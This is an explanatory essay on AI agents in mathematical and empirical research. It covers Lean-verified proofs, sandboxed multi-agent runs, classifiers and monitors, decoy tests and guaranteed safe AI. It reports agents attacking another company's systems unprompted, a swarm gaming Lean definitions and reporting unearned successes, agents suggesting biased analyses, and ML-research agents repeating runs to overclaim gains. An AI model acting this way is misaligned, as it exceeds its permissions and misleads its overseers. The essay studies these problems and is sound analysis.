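Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more because he sees no point once AI can do it. Tao has stepped away from the community to do other work. Van Doorn still enjoys the work. He says that the ideas in many of his recent papers came from AI, and that his part is to understand them and make the proofs simpler and more general.

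The October release drew a sharper reaction. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians founded a month earlier, said mathematicians had not asked for this work and called the publication of 700 documents at once a display of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and Tao shared the statement. The source for this is *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and corrected or withdrew papers when it found errors. The company had taken advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study before the release, and it has promised to pay for workshops on understanding major AI results.

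These events suggest that an agent's unwanted results use people's time as well as computing. On the Erdős site, volunteers had to read the submissions, search for earlier work and explain what was wrong. Lean could take over much of the checking, but it cannot do the literature search that Feng and colleagues found hardest. Large numbers of correct proofs would still take up the time of the few people who know the old papers.

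### How to test an agent's choices

First Proof has moved closer to a suitable test. In its third batch, 30 experts reviewed anonymous submissions and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A wrong solution could lose points, while a blank one scored zero, so the scoring discouraged submissions that would waste referees' time. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed for correctness on nine of the ten problems but received full marks for exposition on only four. However, people set the problems, so the scores don't measure how well a system chooses problems to work on.

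To test that, the developers would have to let an agent pick its own problems and publish a list of everything it attempted, including the failures. For each result, the agent would also estimate the probability that somebody had already proved it. Specialists would then search the literature, and the developers would wait a year in case earlier proofs turned up. Five of the nine Aletheia results that once seemed new turned out not to be, which gives a useful baseline. Feng and colleagues say that this very rarely happens to results by human mathematicians, so an agent would have to do much better to be worth trusting.

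Worth is harder to measure, but experts could compare results without knowing where they came from. The agent would choose its ten best theorems of the year. Reviewers would see these mixed with ten others picked at random from its valid results and ten by human mathematicians in the same field. If the reviewers did not prefer the agent's favourites to the random ones, its choices would add nothing, even if every proof was correct. It would take longer, but be more convincing, if mathematicians with no connection to the developer started using the results, as they did with the unit distance construction.

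Nobody has published a test like this. AutoMath's value for R(B_8, B_10) is a result on a problem an agent found for itself, but it is one small result. Until there is a longer record, it would make sense to let agents explore as many questions as their budget allows but strictly limit how many results they may submit to people. An agent with five submissions a year would have to decide which of its theorems mattered, and people would have time to check those decisions.

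## Does checking the proof limit what an agent does while working?

If an agent copied a proof out of a mathematician's private files, Lean's kernel would still accept the proof. Anyone who cares how an agent behaves has to restrict it beforehand, watch it while it works, or read its logs afterward.

While working on a proof, an agent may run programs, go online, spend money, exchange messages with other agents, or publish something. Mathematical work requires some of these much more than others.

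| Action | What a mathematics agent might want it for | How to provide it without open access |
|---|---|---|
| Run programs | Compiling Lean, testing conjectures on small cases | A sandbox with Lean, Mathlib and algebra software |
| Go online | Finding papers and software, learning whether a result is known | A stored copy of the literature |
| Spend money | Computing and calls to a language model | A fixed budget |
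| Message other agents | Dividing the work, sharing lemmas | A shared database that keeps a log |
| Publish | Nothing, until the proof is finished | People decide what to release |

A Lean agent needs permission to run programs, because it has to compile its files. Permission to publish is the easiest to withhold, since a proof is just as valid if a person releases it a week later.

### A machine that releases only a proof

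Supporters of a broad mandate reasonably answer worries about conduct by proposing to isolate the agents. Pure mathematics requires only text and computation, not laboratories, patients or customers, so people can copy what the agents need onto a machine, disconnect it from the outside, and let them do as they like there. When the agents finish, a single file leaves the machine, and other computers check it and discard it if it fails. An agent that deletes another agent's work or searches for bugs in Lean would then waste computing time but harm nobody outside the project.

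The argument doesn't depend on who chose the problem, so it would apply to a broad mandate as well as a narrow one. Some evidence also supports it. The agents that resolved 30% of the OEIS conjectures worked in a container with no network connection, and access to 476,000 papers did not improve their results.

The file an agent produces can be unsafe to compile, because compiling Lean source can run other programs. Buzzard used a sandbox for the Fermat code for this reason. The machine should therefore release an export that can't run programs, instead of the source. A true theorem can itself be harmful, for instance if it leads to a fast way of breaking encryption that people still use.

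Calling the sandbox "sealed" also raises a practical difficulty. A large language model usually runs in a data center, while the sandbox holds only the tools it uses, so some connection has to carry text between the two. If several agents work together, they also need connections to each other. How well the argument holds up depends on what passes through those connections, and Anthropic's two runs on Fermat's Last Theorem give some idea of what that involves.

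### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

The first run began on 7 August 2026 and reached the theorem on 17 August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal, and no mathematics after that. They occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. For example, Tianyi Peng, the researcher who led the work, told the agents that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and asked them to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

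Dozens of agents divided up the rest. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng built with collaborators at Columbia University. It lets people and agents work in parallel on parts of a project, which Peng's Columbia group calls "missions" (DAPLab, 2026). A shared graph links each theorem to the smaller statements its proof relies on. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, or use the graph to find unproved statements that were ready to work on.

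Agents also reviewed each other's work, usually checking that a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it. This caught several false statements. On the last evening, an agent objected to a lemma that another had already approved. The reviewer had assumed that if r times one map equals r times another, the two maps must be equal. This can fail, just as doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock on a clock face both give 2 o'clock. The reviewer found its mistake and decided to post a correction.

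The kernel would never have accepted a proof of the false lemma, so these reviews saved time but did not affect whether the final theorem was right. In this respect, machine checking limits how agents can behave toward each other, because none can get credit for a lemma it hasn't proved.

Checking proofs doesn't verify the other things agents tell each other, such as how long a task will take. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that another had estimated a few days for a lemma whose planned proof needed Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project expected to take months. On the tenth day, a step labelled "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes. These look like honest mistakes. But an agent trying to slow the project down could give bad estimates on purpose, or claim tasks and leave them idle, and every proof the team eventually produced would still be valid.

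When the platform marked the theorem as proved, an excited team member asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent answered that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Prove2Me had checked each proof only against the statements it relied on. Two theorems could each pass this check even if they depended on each other, so someone still had to confirm that none of the reasoning was circular. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning and built them as a single project the day after that.

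Anthropic's account of the run mentions no misconduct, and the agents in it readily admit mistakes. However, the run produced about six billion tokens of output, and Claude chose most of the excerpts in the account. The excerpts show that agents can behave well in such a project, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show how often agents behaved badly.

The code contains one clue about how agents treat limits. Lean stops a computation that runs too long, but an author can raise the limit for a file or theorem. About 11,700 of the Fermat files set their own limits, some up to 2,000 times Lean's default, and some removed the limit entirely. The corresponding version of Mathlib had five such lines. Lean allows this, so it was not misconduct, and the kernel still accepts the proofs. But it suggests that important limits, such as a cap on spending, should be set where the agents cannot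 edit them.

People outside Anthropic can learn little else from the proof about how the agents behaved. The agents' notes in the code mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and Anthropic removed them before publication.

### A thousand agents behind a gateway

Anthropic repeated the exercise with a much larger team and without a researcher steering it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers. The lead was to split up the problem and assign the parts. The helpers were to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. The only messages during the run were 19 automatic reminders to the lead of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

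| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities and encouragement | None |
| Supplied mathematics | The goal, Mathlib and two earlier Lean projects | 60 statements and their definitions, a one-sentence sketch, Mathlib and 47 proved lemmas |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | A shared database and code repository |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
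| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | About 13 million lines | Just under 2 million lines |

The second run is close to the sealed machine in the argument. Each agent had a sandbox on its own small virtual machine, with no internet access. Its only outside connection was to a gateway, which passed requests to the language model, the code repository and the database. A grader checked the proofs that agents submitted. The agents had fixed targets but could choose their methods, as proponents of the second of the three views recommend.

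Besides sandboxing the agents, Anthropic had a classifier check every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor review the agents' actions offline. A classifier can stop a harmful command, but it has to judge quickly, with little information about what comes next. An offline monitor can look for patterns across many actions, but only after they have happened. Martin justifies combining these defenses by saying that no single layer is enough to contain a team of agents.

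People could not have done this supervision by hand, because a thousand agents working for 28.7 hours add up to more than three years of continuous work. Supervision on that scale relies on automatic judgments about whether an action is acceptable, and nothing like a proof checker's kernel exists to verify those judgments. A clean report from a monitor means only that it detected no problem, which is much weaker evidence than several independent checkers can give for a theorem, where they can leave almost no doubt.

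A person supervising an agent's conduct doesn't have to understand the mathematics. A command that tries to reach an outside server looks much the same whether the agent is working on Ribet's theorem or on school algebra. Mathematics agents also have few legitimate reasons to run such commands, so a monitor should raise fewer false alarms than it would for an agent that books travel or manages a company's servers.

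The run also shows that agents can work efficiently in isolation. They finished sooner than the first team and used fewer tokens, although they had a newer model, a list of milestones and some finished lemmas to start from. The run is weaker evidence about open problems, because mathematicians have known how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that the first formalization faithfully follows the early literature and that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from it. Agents looking for a proof that nobody has found may have more use for outside help.

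Agents can disrupt each other's work even when they behave well. When the team first ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Moving the agents to separate machines solved this, but meant more computers to pay for and monitor.

### What changes when agents work in groups

A single instruction can now start a great deal of activity. One example is the August work on the zeta function, three months before Alpöge's proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked a version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. The employee left every mathematical choice to the model, which generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. It did not prove the hypothesis,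 but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from about 42% to more than 66%.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run was far larger, with about ten thousand agents and 130 billion tokens of output. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that it would have cost an ordinary customer between several million and ten million dollars. Checking the proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth that much. But spending is the easiest kind of conduct to control, because the operator can stop paying.

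Some kinds of misbehavior get harder to control as the number of agents grows. Suppose each agent independently has a one in a thousand chance of doing something seriously out of bounds during a run. The chance of at least one incident is then about 5% for a team of 50 and 63% for a team of 1,000. Real agents share notes and often run on the same model, so their lapses may come in clusters, which could make incidents rarer but larger.

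Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 research swarm (a large group of agents) in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, not a real proof. For example, an agent that is allowed to write its own definition of a "good" graph can define the word so that every graph is good, then prove in one line that a particular graph is. Lean accepts the proof, and the list of axioms looks normal.

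A comparison with trusted definitions would expose this kind of shortcut, so the problem is partly one of checking outcomes. It is also one of conduct, because the swarm kept reporting successes it had not earned. In the second Fermat run, Anthropic supplied the definitions used in the 60 statements, which left much less room for such shortcuts.

A score that a computer can check does not keep agents within bounds. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations attacked the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, though no one had told them to. Those agents had a cybersecurity task, and a mathematics agent has less reason to access other people's computers. But it may still try to get more processing power, look at the grader, or read a paper behind a paywall.

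Mathematics may be one of the easier subjects for a group of agents to work on safely. Anthropic observes that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another, and tested this by having swarms spend 12 hours building a fantasy game for the web. One agent's change to a game can break another's work unnoticed, whereas an agent in a Lean project depends mostly on the statements of other agents' theorems, which stay the same however strange the proofs are.

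### What a sealed agent would miss

The sealed machine best suits an agent with a fixed target. If people supply the statement to prove, they can also work out which definitions and papers the agent is likely to need. An agent with a broad mandate may turn to a field nobody expected, as AutoMath could when it looked for its own problems. It also has to find out whether its questions have already been answered.

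Gusev and Bernal Neira, at the other extreme, gave groups of agents a description of a field, a folder of papers, access to computing tools, and permission to get more papers and tools. The agents' standing instruction was to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. In the researchers' earlier systems, a person directed the research and checked each result before the work moved on. In their experience, this mostly made the agents stop and wait, while the freer arrangement produced results within a day.

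They changed the procedure while models were improving and did not hold other conditions fixed, so their experience is not a controlled comparison. It is an argument against making agents ask for approval at every step, but a much weaker one against automatic supervision of the kind Anthropic used, which lets agents continue unless they try something forbidden.

The operators could give agents access to more papers without the open internet by storing a large collection on the machine and adding to it when the agents ask. This may work better than web access. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a benchmark on finding relevant literature in which searching the full text of papers clearly beat searching the open web, though the models it tested were older and found under a tenth of the hardest targets. A stored collection would still miss unpublished work, recent results and sources that nobody had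 scanned, and several of Aletheia's "new" answers turned out to already exist in obscure places like these.

In the Fermat excerpts, Claude sometimes reconstructs old papers from memory. At one point it tries to recall why Wiles's argument needs special care at the prime 5, goes through several half-remembered statements, and eventually works out the reason. A faulty memory does little harm here, because Lean would reject a proof that relied on it. But no such check would catch the agent misremembering whether a problem was still open.

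A strict seal also withholds much of what mathematicians want. If only a proof file comes out, they get no explanation of the ideas or account of failed approaches. Xena makes a similar point about the Fermat code. Buzzard still plans to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and guesses that Anthropic will feel its job is done. The agents could also write an explanation, but the machine would then release prose that no kernel has checked. How useful a sealed machine is therefore depends on whether someone wants certainty or understanding.

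Sealing could help with disputes over credit, though. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked with AI for about a year on the breakdown of solutions to fluid equations, and posted their proofs the day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Buckmaster says OpenAI's run began after word of their progress had reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to Codex, the company's coding agent. A sealed run with a complete record of its input documents and instructions would let an outsider see what the agents had to work with, though not what the model had learned in training.

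### Two experiments

One useful experiment would measure how much isolation hinders agents' research. A team of agents would work on the same open problems three times from the same starting point, first on a sealed machine with a stored library, then with read-only web access, and then with an ordinary internet connection. Half of the time, the agents would choose the problems themselves. Counting the theorems that specialists judged new and worth having would show whether agents with a broad mandate need outside access.

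A second experiment would measure the agents' conduct by putting harmless decoys within their reach, such as spare computing power that the instructions forbid them to use, or what looks like the grader's private settings. The organizers would count how many agents used a decoy, how many left it alone and how many reported another agent for using it. Outside reviewers would read a random sample of logs, including some in which the monitors had found nothing.

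A test with decoys would need many runs to give much reassurance. If none of 1,000 independent agents touched a decoy, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about three agents in a team of that size. Agents that share a database are not independent, so the organizers would need many separate teams.

If the sealed teams proved nearly as much as the connected ones, there would be little reason to give mathematics agents open internet access, and the agents could have a very broad mandate on a machine that people carefully kept sealed. If the sealed teams proved much less, the choice would depend on how many agents went for the decoys. Even a few per thousand would be a strong reason to keep the machine sealed and accept fewer theorems.

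## Why an experiment cannot be checked as a proof can

A mathematics agent can work on a sealed machine because everything needed to check its proof fits in a file. An agent that studies drugs, crops or materials depends on the outside world, even if it only analyses data that others collected.

A Lean theorem, together with its definitions, states completely what its proof has to establish. By contrast, an AI agent's report that a compound lowers blood pressure leaves out the dose, the kind of patient and how long the effect lasts. A detailed trial plan can supply these, but it cannot list conditions that nobody knows are important, such as an impurity in one batch.

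The kernel gives the same result every time it runs on the same file, usually within minutes. A clinical trial takes months or years, and a second trial gives somewhat different numbers even if the doctors follow the same plan, because they treat different patients. If the agent publishes its data and code, other people can quickly repeat the analysis, but that does not repeat the trial itself.

Once several up-to-date checkers accept a proof, it does not matter how many attempts the agent needed to find it. But statistical tests accept some false results by design. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 tests of useless compounds will seem to show an effect, so a reader needs to know how many compounds the agent tested.

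Checking a proof also requires no observations of the world, whereas the trial's data come from instruments and people. If the blood-pressure monitors were faulty, analyzing the data might never reveal it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that in much of empirical science "the verifier is not the analysis but nature", meaning controls, independent replications and experiments that can distinguish between rival explanations. Agents that speed up the analysis without doing more of these checks can produce many plausible but wrong findings.

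### A thousand hypotheses

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Its tests have 80% power, meaning they detect 80% of real effects, and a 5% false positive rate. The agent finds about 8 of the 10 real effects but also reports about 50 of the 990 false hypotheses as true, so only about 14% of its findings are correct.

Suppose an independent team repeats each of these experiments once. About 6.4 of the 8 true findings replicate, along with 2.5 of the false ones, so 72% of the replicated findings are true. Replication helps a lot and requires only about 58 more experiments, but the project has missed nearly four of the ten real effects. If the same agent had tried 1,000 conjectures in Lean and proved 8, all 8 would be theorems without any replication.

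This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the agent tests each hypothesis once, using an analysis fixed beforehand. In practice, an agent can choose which patients to exclude, which outcome to measure and which other factors to adjust for. Suppose it tries five analyses of each hypothesis and reports the best one. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

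| What the agent and the replicators do | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed analysis | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| One fixed analysis, then a replication | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Best of five analyses | 10 | 224 | 4% |
| Best of five, then a replication of the reported analysis | 8 | 11 | 42% |
| Best of five, then a replication that also takes the best of five | 10 | 51 | 16% |

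Different analyses of the same data usually overlap, so five of them do less damage than these figures suggest. But an agent can easily try hundreds. Replication is also much less useful if the replicators have the same freedom to choose their analysis.

An agent that can investigate anything may also test more hypotheses that are unlikely to be true, which would make a larger share of its findings false. If only one of the 1,000 hypotheses is true, fewer than 2% of its findings are true, even with a single fixed analysis.

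### Do agents choose the analysis that looks best?

Some AI agents suggest ways to skew an experiment, particularly when a person wants a certain answer. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) covers agents that help people run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended ways to get a positive result, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. The user's request can sound innocent, as when someone asks whether there are valid reasons to remove a date. The team now audits finished sessions for such cases.

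*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found a weaker effect. It told two coding agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis, and ran each agent 20 times. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, a change within the margin of error. The instruction had more effect on the conclusions the agents drew from their estimates. This kind of bias is easier to catch, because a reader can compare the conclusions with the estimates.

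Selective analysis can be hard to detect from a single report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents different personas and found that they explored different sets of analyses. An analysis may use standard methods, sensible controls and code that anyone can rerun, and still be unusual among the analyses the agent could have reported.

The traditional remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends it for studies that use AI agents as the subjects. One more trial takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers can choose among thousands of reasonable combinations of prompt, model and scoring rule. This makes it easy to keep trying until they get the result they want, so cheap experiments alone don't make science as checkable as mathematics.

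*Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes rerunning an AI agent on many random parts of the data to estimate how much more likely it is to report an analysis when the result looks good. The method then uses this estimate to correct the reported p-value, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. This would not work with a human analyst, who would remember the earlier runs. The method restores some of the repeatability of a proof check, but it cannot correct for a faulty instrument or an unrepresentative sample.

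### Between a proof and an experiment

Some kinds of research have a check that is stronger than a statistical test but either covers less or rests on more assumptions than a proof in Lean.

| Kind of work | What the check establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A construction scored by a program | This object has the required properties | The scoring program is correct |
| A formula matched to a known number | The first 20 or so digits agree | The rest agree too |
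| Verified software | The program meets its specification | The specification is right and the hardware works |
| A formalized derivation in physics | The conclusion follows from the starting equations | The equations describe nature |

AlphaEvolve, the Google system that searches for good hexagon packings, has also improved a lower bound on a kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. A program can check a proposed arrangement by computing the distances between the centres. An arrangement with overlapping spheres fails no matter how many arrangements the system tries, so in this respect the check is as good as a proof. But it shows only that a certain number of spheres fit, not that one more can't.

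Adamczewski and Bloom list this one-sidedness among their reasons for using Lean in FrontierMath Erdős. A scoring program can never confirm that the required object doesn't exist. They cite an estimate that 10–40% of the problems in an earlier benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, are unsolvable for this reason. People also have to write a separate scoring program for each problem, and in July 2026 the benchmark dropped two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions.

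Matching a formula to a number is weaker evidence than a proof. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems. One problem is to find an exact formula for an integral whose value is about 1.77425. The scoring program evaluates the proposed formula and normally accepts it if it agrees with the known value to 20 digits.

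A formula with no adjustable parts would have roughly a one in 10²⁰ chance of matching the answer by luck, so even a billion such formulas would be very unlikely to produce a false match. The risk comes from formulas fitted to the answer. A fraction with a ten-digit numerator and a ten-digit denominator can come close to almost any 20-digit number. Wang and colleagues therefore show the model at most five digits, and a language model screens answers for forbidden methods such as hard-coded constants. They regard the formulas that pass as high-confidence conjectures until someone proves them.

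Verified software comes with a proof, but the proof is about a program. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, is a well-known success. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verified components such as seL4 held up when experts repeatedly tried to break into real systems that used them, including a manned helicopter.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the limits of formal verification with the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified software on the spacecraft. They showed that bugs in the code would not make it fail, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures,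 perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

### An error in a twenty-year-old physics paper

Lean can check the long mathematical derivations in theoretical physics. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) found an error this way in a widely cited 2006 paper.

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds another. Its potential, V, gives the energy for each possible value of the two fields. Physicists call the potential stable if it has a lowest limit, since otherwise the fields could keep losing energy forever. The potential can be written as

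```
V = K₀ · J₂(k) + K₀² · J₄(k)
```

Here K₀ measures the overall size of the fields. The three numbers in k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) describe how the fields compare with each other, and their squares sum to at most 1. J₂ and J₄ depend only on k.

The 2006 paper claimed that V is stable exactly when, for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This is wrong because each k can have its own lower limit without there being a single limit that works for all of them. The claim looks right if you fix k and increase K₀ because, when J₄ is positive, the squared term eventually dominates and V never falls below −J₂²/(4J₄).

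In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, where k₂ is also zero, so the 2006 condition holds. But when k₁ = cos t, k₂ = −sin t and k₃ = 0 for a small angle t, the lowest value of V is about −1/t². This is −100 at t = 0.1 and −10,000 at t = 0.01, so V has no lower limit. The corrected condition requires that J₄ is never negative and that there is a single number c, the same for every k, such that J₂² is at most 4cJ₄ whenever J₂ is negative.

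Tooby-Smith found the error without looking for one. He chose the paper because it was a standard reference and its mathematical style would make it easy to formalize, and he wrote the Lean code with little help from AI. He believes this is the first significant error that formalization has found in a physics paper. It affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and he doesn't expect it to change many later results. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it is worrying that one of the first physics papers anyone tried to formalize contained an error, even though it was chosen as likely to be correct.

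Lean verified what follows from the formula for V, but the formula and the definition of stability were inputs. Only experiments can show whether a second Higgs doublet exists. An agent with a fairly broad mandate could still do useful work here by deriving the consequences of many models and leaving physicists to decide which are worth testing.

The inputs take effort to review. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, built a tool to find the parts of a Lean project that can affect what a chosen theorem means. For one version of Carleson's theorem, a result in pure mathematics, a reviewer has to read 5 of the 1,963 definitions and theorems behind it. For Wick's theorem, from quantum field theory, a reviewer has to read 94 of 196. The comparison covers only a few projects, but it suggests that a physics theorem can leave people more to check than one in pure mathematics, even when Lean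 has verified the whole proof.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for extending proof to the physical world is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want powerful AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, which has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
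- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

One proposed example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model would relate a molecule's structure to disease. The specification would require the machine to refuse any sequence that could help produce a pathogen. For each order, the verifier would have to show that the risk stays below a set limit.

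The verifier can have most of Lean's advantages, including a small checker. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a safe way to get the proofs, which is to use an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and adds to a library of formal facts. The agent would learn only mathematics and computer science, and its actions would have no meaningful influence on the world.

The Lean agents of 2026 know a great deal about the world, so the machine they work on has to isolate them.

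Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody can prove that the symbols describe the world correctly. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Someone would also have to measure the body's starting state in enough detail for the simulation.

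A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues need. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Verifying this may only require comparing each order with a list of those pathogens, which is a problem about symbols. But the guarantee would be much weaker, since a newly designed pathogen would not be on the list.

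### Can a guarantee allow for a wrong model?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and answer that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. To get 99.9% for 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in a million.

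Somebody has to estimate ε from observations or experiments, with all the difficulties of the thousand hypotheses. Even if the proof is perfect, the guarantee is no better than this estimate.

An average error rate can also be misleading when an AI searches for plans that pass. Among millions of candidate plans, some will pass only because the model is wrong about them, and those plans are especially useful to a system trying to do something the specification should forbid. The same happens in mathematics, where misformalized statements collect among the solved ones. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a formal version of this criticism, in which a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the model is badly wrong. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), also concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe to use.

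Dalrymple and colleagues have two other replies. The first is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's model could be inside a neural network that nobody can interpret. A guarantee also has to hold for every plan the verifier approves, while an attacker needs to be right about only one. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and they at least write theirs down. This is a good reason to build explicit models, but it does not make the assumptions more likely to be true.

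Nora Ammann, a co-author, defends the approach in more detail in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She says that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a safety proof may need only the prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model has to allow for everything that could really happen, but it may also allow for things that couldn't. She would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and hands control to a simpler backup system if they differ.

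This works well for a furnace, but a model that allows for too much can't be used to prove anything. A model that allows any temperature is certainly correct, but no furnace will pass a check against it. A commenter on Ammann's post at the Alignment Forum asks how anyone would write a model of human psychology that is broad enough to be correct and narrow enough to be useful. Another, on the LessWrong copy of the post, calls the whole idea "risible" and says that nobody would need a monitor if they really had a guarantee. That last point is too strong, because when a guarantee depends on stated assumptions, people have a good reason to monitor whether they hold.

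### From power grids to firewalls

Research on learned world models has made some progress on measuring the error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that learn a simplified model of an environment and measure how far that model differs from the environment. These methods could give ε a firmer basis, at least in environments similar to the one where the system learned.

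The largest practical test was going to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed at ARIA, a British government research agency. Its aim was to demonstrate guarantees in physical systems such as energy grids. According to ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has cancelled the next funding round for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. Existing physical projects will run to completion, and Ammann has taken over as director.

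ARIA attributes the change to AI progressing faster than expected, not to a failure to build world models, but its funding has moved toward the problems where a world model is easiest to write. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple gives the example of a formally verified firewall. He expects a proof kernel to be much harder for AI systems to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* dismisses formal models of biology as far beyond current science, but he is also broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, though he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

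In her 2026 programme thesis, Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. For scientific models, such as climate or epidemic models, she suggests that the goal may have to shift from verifying that a model is correct to verifying that it is consistent. An agent could do a lot of useful work of this kind, such as finding that two parts of an epidemic model define the infection rate differently. But if both parts assume the same wrong incubation period, the model will pass a consistency check, and only data from patients can correct it.

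## What AI agents have reported from empirical research

An AI agent can do machine-learning research without a laboratory, because the experiments run on computers, and it can run hundreds of them in a few days. This should make machine learning one of the easier empirical sciences for agents, although scores vary randomly from run to run and people often have to judge what the scores mean.

### Competing with a human training method

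*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training technique, a way to improve a language model after its initial training on text. Each model had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and no internet access. The technique had to score better than a strong existing method. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

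The task set the goal and let the agent choose the method. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous count, but its method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from outside the scope of the task. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only the gain within scope, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

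Both models had claimed more. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Suppose a useless method scores the same as the baseline on average, with a standard deviation of one point. A single run is equally likely to score above or below the baseline, but the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above it on average.

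Testing the winning model on new questions would remove only part of this illusion, because scores vary with the training run as well as the test. A lucky run can produce a model that really is slightly better, even if the method is no improvement. To find out whether the method caused the gain, researchers have to train several new models with it and average their scores.

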